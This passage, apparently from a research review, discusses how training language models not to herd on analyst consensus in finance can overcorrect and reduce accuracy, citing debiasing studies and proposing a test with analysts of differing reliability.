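Training that improves a model's herding score can make its judgements less accurate. Suppose an analyst is right about 80 per cent of takeover rumours, and a model judging alone is right about 60 per cent of them. A model that copies the analyst is also right about 80 per cent of them. Training it to ignore analysts lowers its accuracy to 60 per cent, and training it to contradict them lowers its accuracy to 20 per cent, even though the model that contradicts them would get the best herding score.

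*Fin-Bias* says that its trained models internalise a scepticism towards strong human consensus. But each of its reports contains the view of only one analyst or firm, and those views were nearly worthless over the next three months. Training on them gives a model no examples of when expert agreement deserves trust. Hansen and Lee's traders already trusted the crowd too little, so more scepticism might not help them.

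A model that overcorrects for a bias can still appear to have improved. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the herding story made 12 of the models accept fewer than half as many true claims, yet their overall accuracy rose slightly. A developer who trained a model to be more sceptical, and checked only its accuracy on a similar set of claims, could see the same improvement and not notice that the model was rejecting more true claims.

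Some evidence from outside finance suggests that prompts meant to discourage a bias can lower accuracy. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that discouraged a bias with prompts that brought it out, using GPT-4o mini and two open models. The discouraging prompts worked well against a preference for the first option in a list. But on judgement biases, a group that includes anchoring, accuracy was 4.4 points lower with the discouraging prompts.

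The researchers also reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent by changing the open models' internal activity. Llama's scores on other tests barely fell, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 points when the researchers targeted judgement biases. They found the pattern to change by contrasting a statement that similar past cases are often a reliable guide with a statement that they aren't. But in investing, similar past cases are often the best evidence. Someone judging a merger should start from how often similar mergers fail, and a model pushed away from past cases might neglect that rate.

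Any loss of ability from reducing bias is easiest to see when a study reports both. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) does this for social stereotypes, reporting average bias as low as 2 per cent with 90 per cent accuracy on reasoning tests. Park and colleagues likewise tested their single-neuron adjustment on seven benchmarks.

General ability tests aren't enough to check a model trained not to herd, because it can stay good at mathematics while getting worse at judging which sources to believe. Researchers could give the trained model the same rating from two analysts, one described as right 80 per cent of the time on such questions and the other as no better than chance. The first analyst should change the model's answer more often than the second. If both change it equally often, the model isn't distinguishing good analysts from bad ones, even if it rarely herds.
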